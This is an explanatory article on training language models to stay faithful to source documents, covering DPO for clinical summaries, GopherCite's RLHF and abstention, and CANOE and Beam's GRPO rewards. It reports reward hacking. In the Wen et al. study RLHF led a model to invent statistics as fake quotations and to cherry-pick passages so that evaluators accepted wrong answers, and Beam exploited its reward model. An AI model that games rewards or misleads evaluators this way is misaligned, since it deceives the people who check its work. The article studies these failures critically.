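The two outputs start with the same sentence. Its words have the same probabilities in both, so they cancel out of the DPO loss, leaving only the decision to stop or to add the ultrasound. Supervised fine-tuning on the revision alone would train the model mostly on the shared sentence, which was already correct. But the revision is shorter, so the pair also teaches the model to stop earlier. DPO can pick up any consistent difference between preferred and rejected outputs, including length and style.

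The loss also depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it would be the same if the revision's probability had halved to 0.01 and the draft's had fallen to a sixteenth of its value, 0.005. Both outputs would be less likely than before, and the loss alone does not determine what the model would write instead.

The formula comes from RLHF, which trains a model to get high scores from a reward model without moving too far from its starting point, the reference model. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by *e*^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the output's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The reward must therefore equal *β* log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), where π is the trained model and π₀ the reference model, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. In a standard model of human choice, a person prefers one output to another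 with probability σ(*r*₊ − *r*₋). The constant cancels in the subtraction, and the DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability. A developer can therefore train on the pairs without building a reward model.

### How strong is the evidence for 15 errors?

Seethakantha and colleagues do not state how many summaries the clinicians marked, but there were probably 20 per method, as in Hegselmann's study. Two clinicians rated each summary, and the average quality scores for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 are all multiples of 0.025 after allowing for rounding, as they would be with 40 ratings. With 20 summaries per method, there would be 1.45 errors per summary for prompting, 2.85 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.75 for DPO.

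With so few summaries, some of the differences may be due to chance. If errors were independent and two methods equally prone to them, a split at least as uneven as 57 to 29 would occur well under 1% of the time, 29 to 15 about 5% of the time, and 29 to 22 (which the article reports as a 24% reduction from detector-guided revision) about 40% of the time. Errors tend to cluster in particular summaries, so all these splits are more likely than the calculation implies. The harm from fine-tuning on doctors' summaries is therefore fairly well supported, DPO probably helps, and the benefit of revision is uncertain. The article also labels the DPO result as the best of its variants, and picking the best of several results tends to overstate the gain.

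The model may have made fewer errors because it wrote less. The article does not report the length of the summaries, so readers cannot calculate an error rate per claim. But the model trained with DPO scored 3.90 for relevance, compared with 3.23 for the prompted model, which suggests that it left out fewer key points. This may be because the revision instructions asked for missing information, so the preferred summaries were often more complete. Among the revision methods, those with fewer errors also had lower relevance, so the detectors may have removed some useful content along with the mistakes.

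DPO did not reduce the number of contradicted claims, which was 8 both before and after training and made up more than half of the remaining errors. Revision with MedCAT left only 1, so the training pairs probably included corrections of contradicted claims. DPO may not have helped because a model can avoid many unsupported claims through a general habit, such as not mentioning tests it cannot find in the record, but has to read the particular record correctly to avoid contradicting it. A wrong dose can be more dangerous for a patient than an extra one-word description, so the drop in total errors may overstate the gain in safety.

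MedCAT also produced surprisingly useful pairs. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested a MedCAT-based detector on model-written summaries, it found about 20% of the errors, and only 3.4% of its flags were right. The revision instructions may have limited the harm from wrong flags, because they told the model to keep any marked passage that was accurate. But the trained model made fewer errors than the revisions it learned from, 15 compared with 25. Training on many pairs could explain this by strengthening a tendency that is weak in each pair, but a gap of this size would also arise by chance about 15% of the time.

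### Changing the model instead

OpenAI's GPT-5 made 36 errors when prompted for the same task, compared with 29 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and GPT-5 may have made more claims in total, since it covered more of the key points, with a relevance score of 4.08. GPT-5's error count is still surprising, because GPT-4 made only 9 errors in 20 summaries in the earlier study. If the later test also had 20 summaries, either GPT-5 was four times as prone to error as GPT-4 on this task or the later clinicians were stricter. The error counts from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

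Seethakantha and colleagues also tested two smaller models:

| Model | Errors when prompted | Errors after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15 | 13 |

Google's Gemma 3 4B has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but with prompting alone it made as few errors as the larger model did after DPO. The comparison is not exact, because one clinician counted the errors for the two smaller models, while two counted them for Llama 3.1 8B and resolved their disagreements. This may not matter much, since in Hegselmann's study each student's first count for the model-written summaries (1.23 and 1.18 errors per summary) was close to the agreed figure of 1.14.

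The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the training. A developer who plans to fine-tune needs human-labelled summaries to test the result anyway, and can use the same records to compare several models first. Gemma made only two fewer errors after DPO, so training may help less when the starting model is already good.

### Adding errors to good summaries

Preference pairs can also start from a good summary. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used reference summaries as the preferred outputs and damaged copies of them as the rejected ones. Judging by the paper's examples, most of the summaries were of news stories. A program found the names, numbers and dates, and a language model replaced them with false ones. The model then paraphrased some of the sentences and added details that were not in the source.

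The table gives the share of statements that GPT-4o judged faithful for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Parameters | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO helped the smallest models most and had no advantage over supervised fine-tuning for the two largest. Even the smallest model's gain is uncertain, because a fuller version of the results gives that model a score of 0.74 before training, and its score after DPO has a standard deviation of 0.04. Supervised fine-tuning did no harm here, unlike in the hospital study, probably because the reference summaries were closer to their sources.

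The kind of damage affected the score. With false names and numbers alone, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.71, slightly worse than with supervised fine-tuning. Adding a little unsupported paraphrase raised the score to 0.77, but adding heavy paraphrase instead left it at 0.71. Lakara and colleagues suggest that when the rejected version reads very differently from the original, the model learns to imitate the original's style instead of its faithfulness. Using three rejected versions of each summary was no better than using one.

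### Producing more realistic errors

A model's own mistakes may be better training material than invented ones. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, produced such mistakes by switching off retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from the source. When they switched off 100 of these in a version of Llama 2 7B, its faithfulness on one set of questions fell from 80.1% to 35.6%. Switching off other, randomly chosen heads had no significant effect. The resulting errors were similar in kind to those of unmodified models. For example, 36% were fabrications, compared with 40% for unmodified models.

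Huang and colleagues trained models on both faithful and damaged answers. They put one tag before each faithful answer and a different tag before each damaged one, so that the models learned to write either kind on request. In use, the software supplies the tag for faithful answers. It can also calculate each word's score under both tags, multiply the faithful score by 1.2 and subtract 0.2 times the other score. A word that scores 3 under the faithful tag and 5 under the other would get 2.6, while a word that scores 3 and 1 would get 3.4. This favours words that the model associates with faithful answers, but requires two sets of predictions for every word.

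The table gives the share of statements that a version of MiniCheck judged supported, averaged across five sets of questions with paragraph-length answers.

| Training | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 2 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on faithful answers | 73.0 | 74.4 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 76.8 | 79.8 |
| Tagged faithful and damaged answers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| Tagged answers, with the score adjustment | 82.4 | 83.8 |

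GPT-4o scored 82.3% when prompted, so the training brought these small models to about the same level. The source of the bad examples mattered here too. With examples made by swapping names, the tagged training gave the 7B model 73.4%, hardly better than supervised fine-tuning. Examples made by asking a model to write unfaithful answers gave 76.4%, and those made by switching off retrieval heads gave 80.0%. Together with the *TrueBrief* results, this suggests that simple substitutions are poor training material, probably because models rarely make such crude mistakes.

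Human raters judged 87.5% of a sample of answers from the fully trained 13B model to be completely supported, up from 76.8% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The evidence on omissions is mixed. The raters scored the answers as more complete (3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2), but on one of the five collections, the share of claims from the reference answers that appeared in the 13B model's answers fell from 47.7% to 42.8%. All the test questions had answers in the documents, so the study does not show whether the model would abstain when it should.

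Training can also target the exact words that are wrong. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), GPT-4o marked unfaithful words and phrases in summaries by several models. The researchers compared three ways of training on the marked text, and all three made summaries more faithful. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the marked words, worked best. It avoids penalising a whole summary for one bad phrase, but depends on GPT-4o marking the right words.

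### When preference pairs reward something else

Developers also use DPO to make models safer or more helpful, and the preference pairs used for this can work against faithfulness. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model, scored a faithful summary above an unfaithful one at successive stages of its training. On safety-related material, this preference dropped sharply at the DPO stage and did not fully recover during later reinforcement learning. On other material it dropped little or not at all, and the finished model preferred faithful summaries more strongly than the original had.

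DPO weakened the model's preference for the faithful summary, but the model still preferred it more than half the time at every stage. A change like this might matter for a record that mentions an overdose or self-harm, and a developer who tests faithfulness only on neutral documents could miss it.

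## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: GopherCite

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses preference pairs to train a reward model, which can score any output. This adds a stage, but developers can also use the reward model to pick the best of several drafts or decide when a system should not answer.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind did all of this in GopherCite, a question-answering system that backs each answer with a quotation. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) documents every stage of RLHF, though GopherCite's scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

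GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and passes the resulting pages to Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher writes a short answer, cites one of the pages and quotes a passage from it as evidence. The system can also work from a single document the user supplies.

### Collecting answers and comparisons

The researchers needed example answers with good quotations, but paying people to write them would have been expensive. Instead, they put a few examples in Gopher's prompt, generated tens of thousands of answers and asked contractors to judge whether each was plausible and supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and supported if the quotation was enough to convince the contractor that the whole answer was true.

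An answer can meet only one of the two criteria. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with external seeds, and quoted a web page containing the same claim. The raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible.

Gopher learned the format through supervised fine-tuning on 5,151 answers that met both criteria. Raters then compared pairs of answers to the same question, each with its quotation, and chose the better one or declared a tie. If only one answer was both plausible and supported, they were instructed to prefer it.

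To find reliable raters, the researchers judged a set of comparisons themselves and kept only people who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. In the first round, 24 of 100 candidates passed, and the pool eventually grew to 113.

The researchers trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs, of which people had compared 27,425. The researchers generated the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which people had labelled claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia.

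### Fitting the reward model

The reward model was a smaller version of Gopher, with 7 billion parameters, adapted to produce a score instead of text. For one comparison, the standard loss is:

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋) )

Here *x* is the question, *y*₊ the answer the rater preferred, *y*₋ the other answer and *r* the reward model's score. As in the DPO loss, σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability.

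Suppose a rater prefers "Patients woke less often on the new inhaler" to "The new inhaler relieves asthma", but the reward model scores them 0.5 and 1.5. The difference is −1, so σ gives 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the scores, σ gives 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. When a rater judged two answers tied, GopherCite's loss pushed their scores together. The reward model also learned to predict whether each answer was both plausible and supported.

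The reward model was given the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as the raters, who saw only the title and the quotation of the page.

### Training against the reward model

In the reinforcement learning stage, Gopher writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts Gopher's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this can reduce the model to a narrow range of answers that score well. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training in effect maximises:

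*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log( π(*y*) / π₀(*y*) )

As in DPO, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer has a reward of 3 and has become 20 times as likely as it was under π₀, the logarithm is 3.0. The reward after the penalty is 2.7 if *β* is 0.1, but zero if *β* is 1, in which case making the answer even more likely brings no gain.

GopherCite weighted the reward at 0.9 and the drift penalty at 0.1. It also deducted points for faulty quotations, such as very short ones or ones that did not match the page. The researchers repeated the cycle of rating and training six times, using the latest models to produce new answers for people to rate.

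### Results on two sets of questions

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and on 121 from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. In the "best of" rows, the system generated 16 or 64 answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

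| Method | Natural Questions (%) | ELI5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4 | 36.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 | 46.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0 | 57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8 (64) | 66.9 (16) |
| Reference answer and evidence chosen by people | 83.5 | not available |

Reinforcement learning improved single answers by about 10 points on both sets, but choosing among many drafts helped more. The best result on Natural Questions used no reinforcement learning, although it beat the reinforcement-learning version by only six questions, which could be due to chance. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the drafts more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. They had also trained on four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions.

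Using the reward model for reinforcement learning takes extra compute once, during training, while using it to choose the best of 64 answers means generating 64 answers to every question. The researchers also picked 64 and 16 because these numbers of drafts gave the best results, so the top scores may be slightly inflated.

### Abstaining when the score is low

GopherCite could replace an answer with "I don't know" when the answer's reward score fell below a cut-off. When it answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, the share of good answers rose from 80% to over 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to over 80% on ELI5. The reward score worked better for choosing which questions to answer than the probability Gopher gave to each answer.

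The percentages translate into roughly these numbers of answers:

| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answering all 115 | 92 | 23 |
| Natural Questions, answering 70% | 72 | 8 |
| ELI5, answering all 121 | 81 | 40 |
| ELI5, answering 70% | 68 | 17 |

On Natural Questions, abstention therefore removed about 15 bad answers and 20 good ones. On ELI5 it removed about 23 bad answers and 13 good ones. A developer can move the cut-off without retraining, so a hospital could choose a stricter one than a general search tool would.

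The test does not show how well GopherCite recognises that a source lacks the answer, because the researchers selected questions with known answers. A low score might also reflect a clumsy answer or a badly chosen quotation.

Developers can also train the model itself to abstain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Beam received 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than abstaining only when Beam's confidence was above 50%, the same threshold as with the one-point penalty in the calculation by Kalai and colleagues.

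Beam rarely abstained at first, and reinforcement learning cannot reward behaviour that never occurs. Reflection therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on examples, about two-thirds of which were abstentions. Before reinforcement learning, when Beam abstained on a question after brief reasoning, it gave a wrong answer 41% of the time after longer reasoning. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 12%.

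An earlier version of the reward used five levels to distinguish confident answers from hedged ones. Beam learned to exploit it because the judge inferred confidence from the wording. The questions had no source document, so the results concern Beam's recall of its training data. A model that has learned to answer "I don't know" when it can't recall a fact may still supply details that a document leaves out.

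### Genuine quotations that do not support the claim

GopherCite's software could force every quotation to be verbatim. Gopher marked the start and end of each quotation, and between the markers the software blocked any word that would not continue a passage in the supplied pages. For example, if Gopher were quoting the asthma notice and had written "Two of them left the", the software would allow only "trial" as the next word. Gopher could write anything outside the quotation, so the method guaranteed nothing about the answer itself.

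The hand-written examples in Gopher's first prompts also joined separate fragments with an ellipsis, which can change the meaning. In the asthma notice, only two people left the trial, but a model could join two genuine fragments of the notice to produce "Those who used the new inhaler [...] left the trial early because of headaches".

More often, the quotation lacks information needed to support the answer. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a passage that described it as a Roman Catholic church and a historic monument. The passage did not mention the cathedral's fame, and the raters marked the answer as unsupported.

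Raters can also miss a dropped qualification. GopherCite answered a question about microwave ovens by stating that cooking food in one "might actually promote nutrient retention". The quoted page limited this to "some cases", but the raters accepted the answer as supported. The science summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee studied lost qualifications in a similar way.

A quotation can fully support an answer but misrepresent the document if the next paragraph withdraws the claim or reports contrary evidence. Neither the raters nor the reward model saw that next paragraph, so they could not detect the problem. The rating instructions may have made it worse by suggesting that shorter evidence was better. GopherCite's ratings therefore measure whether a quotation supports the answer, which is a weaker standard than faithfulness to the whole source.

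An answer can also be supported by its source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

### Citations and clinical summaries today

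Many chatbots and search tools now attach links to their answers, and some document tools link a sentence to its source passage. A link to a whole page takes readers more work to check than a quotation does, as Menick and colleagues pointed out about LaMDA, an earlier Google chatbot that gave only web addresses. Checking quotations cannot catch a false statement of law once someone removes the quotation marks.

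Hospitals have particular reason to want such links because a patient's record can contain thousands of notes. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models to Support Chart Review*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) summarized the records of patients with heart failure. A language model extracted facts from earlier notes under fixed headings, then combined them into a summary. References at the bottom gave the type and date of each source note.

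Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about eight patients. They had only the record for half of the patients, and the record and a summary for the other half. With a summary, they took 9.45 minutes on average, compared with 10.30 without one, and answered 86.7% of questions correctly, compared with 88.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Physicians who used the summaries more often finished faster, but they chose when to use them, so the summaries may not have been the cause.

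The physicians valued the references for checking the summaries, though some disliked scrolling to the bottom to find them. But the study included no summaries without references, so it cannot show whether the references made checking faster or more accurate. When physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, apparently without consulting the record, even though they knew where to look.

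### When raters reward what looks supported

The main objection to RLHF is that a reward model learns what raters approve of, and raters may approve of an unsupported answer because it looks well supported. GopherCite's results contain a hint of this. When the reinforcement-learning version chose from more drafts on ELI5, its answers had higher reward scores, but raters found fewer of them plausible.

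Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the objection directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a version of Llama 2 7B to answer questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

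They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide which answer was correct. The evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, which wasn't enough time to read it all. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the model's answers, although its accuracy had barely changed. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

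| Reward model | Before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on judgements of arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Trained on general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |

With the reward model trained on arguments, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The model had invented evidence before RLHF too, but some of it had been nonsensical or irrelevant, and its inventions became more convincing afterwards. In one case it made up economic statistics and presented them as quotations, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. GopherCite's software would have blocked the false quotations, but not another tactic that Wen and colleagues observed, in which the model picked genuine fragments of the passage that seemed to favour a wrong answer.

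However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage. The model being trained received only a short opening section, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Since the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not check its answers, training could teach it little except how to sound convincing.

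Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. It stayed close to chance when they used the newer model but kept the original restrictions on the passage, so access to the passage accounted for much of the improvement. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and the remaining wrong answers may still have become more persuasive.

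In reply, Wen's team argued that the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators often cannot check a long document. But the paper did not mention these limits and presented the set-up as standard practice. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that RLHF usually makes models misleading, but better evidence of what can happen when the people or programs giving the rewards have no access to the source. GopherCite's reward model had a similar limitation, since it was given one quotation rather than the whole page, although the quotation was real.

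### Better raters, more specific labels and fresh ratings

One remedy is to use expert raters. GopherCite's screening selected careful people by their agreement with the researchers, so any error the researchers tended to overlook could go undetected. Experts also need enough time. In a test by Wen and colleagues, students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They accepted 29.6% of incorrect programs before the model's training and 47.9% afterwards. The study did not compare evaluators of different ability, so greater expertise might still help. But in the VeriFact study, clinicians often disagreed about unsupported claims even without such a time limit.

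Another remedy is to ask raters for something more specific than a preference. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had raters mark three types of error in answers based on supplied passages: irrelevant or repetitive phrases, facts that the passages did not support, and missing important information. A separate reward model learned to detect each type. The one for unsupported facts gave each sentence +1 if it detected no error and −1 if it did, so training could target the faulty sentence instead of the whole answer.

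Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, about as long as comparing four answers to a question in all six possible pairs, and annotators earned $1.65 for either task. At about a minute per pair, GopherCite's 27,425 human comparisons would take roughly 460 hours, not counting any repeat ratings.

The specific labels were also easier to learn from. A reward model trained on overall preferences predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One trained to recognise the more complete answer was right 70.9% of the time.

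Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback using the reward model for unsupported facts. It detected no error in 74.9% of sentences after supervised fine-tuning, 78.1% after RLHF with preferences and 81.6% after RLHF with error labels. This measure favours RLHF with error labels, which was trained against the same reward model, but the errors people marked in 200 answers from each system gave the same ranking. Judging overall quality, people preferred the model trained on error labels in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on preferences in 24.5%. With 200 examples, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

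Training with several rewards also requires balancing them. Without the reward for supported facts, the model tended to answer directly, ignore the passages and invent details. Without the reward for relevance, it copied large parts of the passages, and its answers became about three-quarters longer. Asking raters to label particular errors should make them less likely to accept a faulty answer because it is persuasive, but the labels still omit any error the rater misses.

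Developers can also keep collecting ratings during training, because a reward model fitted to early outputs may misjudge later ones. Reflection did this for Beam's conversational skills. Every two weeks, it gathered new human ratings of responses from the latest versions of Beam and comparable models to 200 to 300 prompts. Five annotators compared each pair of responses and scored them on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone. The final label was the average of the ratings from the three annotators who agreed most closely.

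Reflection used these ratings to adjust two AI graders, not to train Beam directly. One grader supplied the rewards during training, and the other compared finished versions of the model. The human raters' priorities changed as Beam improved. They cared most about coverage in early versions and more about focus later, so a reward model based only on the first ratings would have encouraged broader answers than they came to want.

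In Reflection's first attempt, Beam's scores peaked early and then collapsed as it learned to exploit its reward model. In a later training run that used fresh ratings, its scores improved steadily to the end. The graders predicted that this version of Beam would beat GLM-5.2, a rival open-weight model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. Reflection had also switched to stronger graders and penalised long answers, so the fresh ratings may explain only part of the improvement.

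New ratings can show that a reward model no longer matches people's judgments, but not that those judgments are wrong. If only one of the five annotators checked carefully enough to find an error, averaging the three closest ratings could hide it. The ratings also covered conversation in general, and correctness was only one of nine attributes. Reflection instead used automatic rewards to train Beam to stay faithful to a supplied document.

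## Reinforcement learning with automatic rewards: CANOE and Beam

Rewards can also come from a computer program or a second model, with no human rater. A program can easily check whether a short answer matches a known one, but checking whether a document supports every claim in a summary is harder. CANOE, a training method published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, relies on short answers and tries to extend the benefit to long ones.

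### Questions with built-in answers

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues began with about 30,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "New Zealand, capital, Wellington". OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote passages and questions from these facts. The object of each fact served as the correct answer, so nobody had to label the data. The final training set had 10,000 questions with four kinds of passage, shown here with invented examples.

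| Kind of passage | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | The passage names Wellington as the capital of New Zealand. | Wellington |
| Reasoning required | The passage gives a singer's birthplace as New Zealand and names its capital. The question asks for the capital of the singer's home country. | Wellington |
| Inconsistent | The passage about New Zealand appears among passages written for other questions, in random order. | Wellington |
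| Counterfactual | The passage names Dunedin as the capital of New Zealand. | Dunedin |

A model that answers from memory gets the counterfactual question wrong, so these examples reward it for using the passage.

During training, the model writes out its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. It can earn up to three points:

- The accuracy reward gives one point if the short answer exactly matches the correct one.
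- The proxy reward gives one point if the long answer leads to the correct short answer. The software replaces the passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again.
- The format reward gives one point if the output has the required structure.

Si and colleagues added the proxy reward because training on short answers alone made the model's longer writing worse. When they asked a model trained that way to summarise an article about a comedy club, it wrote only "Comedy clubs." GPT-4o rated the quality of that model's long outputs at 23.5% on average, compared with 79.7% for the full method.

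### GRPO with a group of four answers

CANOE uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to turn these rewards into changes to the model's weights. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, *m* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of its rewards. Suppose the passage says only that Dunedin is the capital of New Zealand, and the model writes four answers in the correct format:

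| Long answer | Short answer | Accuracy | Proxy | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunedin is the capital of New Zealand. | Dunedin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.90 |
| Dunedin is the capital of New Zealand and its largest city. | Dunedin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.90 |
| The passage names the capital of New Zealand. | Dunedin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.30 |
| Wellington is the capital of New Zealand. | Wellington | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.51 |

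The average reward is 2.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The answer that scored 2 has a negative advantage, even though its short answer is correct, because the rest of the group did better on average. Older algorithms such as PPO train an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect, but GRPO uses the group average.

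If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify small differences in reward. With rewards of 3, 3, 3 and 2, the last answer has an advantage of −1.73, a larger penalty than the wrong answer in the table received. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, leave out the division for this reason.

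GRPO also limits how far a single round of training can push the model. For each answer, it maximises:

min( *w*ᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(*w*ᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*ᵢ )

Here *w*ᵢ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is 0.90, the value rises from 0.90 to 1.08 as the answer becomes 20% more likely, then stops rising. As in RLHF, a separate penalty discourages large changes from the starting model.

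### Results on Llama 3 8B

Si and colleagues compared CANOE with three other ways of training Meta's Llama 3 8B. The first was supervised fine-tuning on the same 10,000 questions. The second, Context-DPO, applies DPO to pairs of faithful and unfaithful short answers. The third, SCOPE, also trains on preferences, but generates its data for one task, in this case summarising BBC news articles.

The table gives three of the eight scores that make up each average. For questions, the score is the percentage of replies that contain the correct answer. For summaries, it is the percentage in which MiniCheck found no unsupported statement.

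| Method | Questions with false documents | Questions with retrieved passages | News summaries | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 58.2 | 44.8 | 64.2 | 57.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 56.4 |
| Context-DPO | 72.9 | 43.8 | 65.2 | 59.8 |
| SCOPE | 64.6 | 46.2 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| CANOE | 80.9 | 51.7 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 42.7 | 57.8 | 80.7 | 65.3 |

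Supervised fine-tuning on CANOE's questions slightly lowered the average score, so the data alone cannot explain CANOE's improvement. Fine-tuning improved results with false documents but more than halved accuracy on retrieved passages.

CANOE's average is higher than GPT-4o's only because three of the eight scores come from tests with false documents, where the correct answer is the one that repeats the falsehood. On the other five, which use ordinary documents, CANOE raised the small Llama model's average from 60.8 to 72.1, still below GPT-4o's 75.3.

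The gains were also smaller for long outputs. The share in which MiniCheck found no unsupported statement rose from 64.2% to 74.4% for news summaries, from 77.1% to 84.4% for simplified texts and from 58.5% to 64.9% for long answers to questions. CANOE's training did not use MiniCheck's verdicts as rewards, so these gains are unlikely to come from the model learning to exploit that checker.

### Unsupported extras that earn full marks

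In the example about New Zealand, one answer adds that Dunedin is the country's "largest city". The passage does not support this, but the answer still earns all three points. The proxy reward tests only whether the long answer contains the information the question asked for, so an answer can pass even if it includes several invented details or omits other important facts from the passage.

A formula in Reflection's report on its Beam model helps to explain what happens to such extras under GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of outputs, its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), change at a rate of roughly:

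2*cgp*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is a constant for the training set-up, and *g* is how much more reward outputs with the behaviour earn than outputs without it, in standard deviations. The behaviour becomes more common if *g* is positive, becomes rarer if *g* is negative, and stays about as common as before if *g* is zero. Change is also slow for rare behaviours. With the same *g*, the log-odds move about 25 times faster when half of the outputs show the behaviour than when 1% do.

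CANOE made long outputs more faithful, even though by this reasoning it should leave many unsupported extras alone. This is possibly because a model that adds details from memory also tends to answer from memory, and so loses points on counterfactual questions. When Si and colleagues replaced the counterfactual examples with true ones, the average score for long outputs fell from 74.6 to 69.7, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

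CANOE also gives the model no practice in abstaining, because every training question has an answer in its passage. One example that Si and colleagues present as a success shows the risk. Before CANOE training, Qwen2.5 7B replied that the passages did not specify what Greeks say when they break plates. After training, it cited an episode of the sitcom *Three's Company* in which a character shouts "Opa!", and suggested that this might be a common phrase in Greek culture. The hedged answer may be helpful, but a sitcom is weak evidence for a national custom, and the same kind of inference from a medical record could present a passing remark as a finding.

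*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) addresses abstention by pairing each question with one passage that contains enough information to answer it and another that doesn't. Its GRPO rewards penalise the model for answering from the insufficient passage and for abstaining when the passage is sufficient. But when the passage is sufficient, a wrong answer still earns more than abstaining, so the reward encourages some guessing.

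### Beam's two training environments

Reflection trained Beam directly on long outputs, using a judge to check every claim. It built the tasks from Wikipedia articles and other web pages, and had a model write nine types of request, such as summaries, fact-finding and lists of pros and cons. For longer inputs, it combined 2 to 40 documents on the same topic. Some requests for these inputs required Beam to compare or combine information from several documents, and others required a chain of four to seven steps, such as finding dates, counting and ranking.

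One judge checks that the reply addresses every part of the request, and another checks that the documents support every claim. This reward can penalise the added "largest city" claim that CANOE's proxy reward misses, and an evasive answer should fail the first check. Reflection adapted the grading instructions from FACTS Grounding but focused on inputs longer than that benchmark's 32,000-token maximum.

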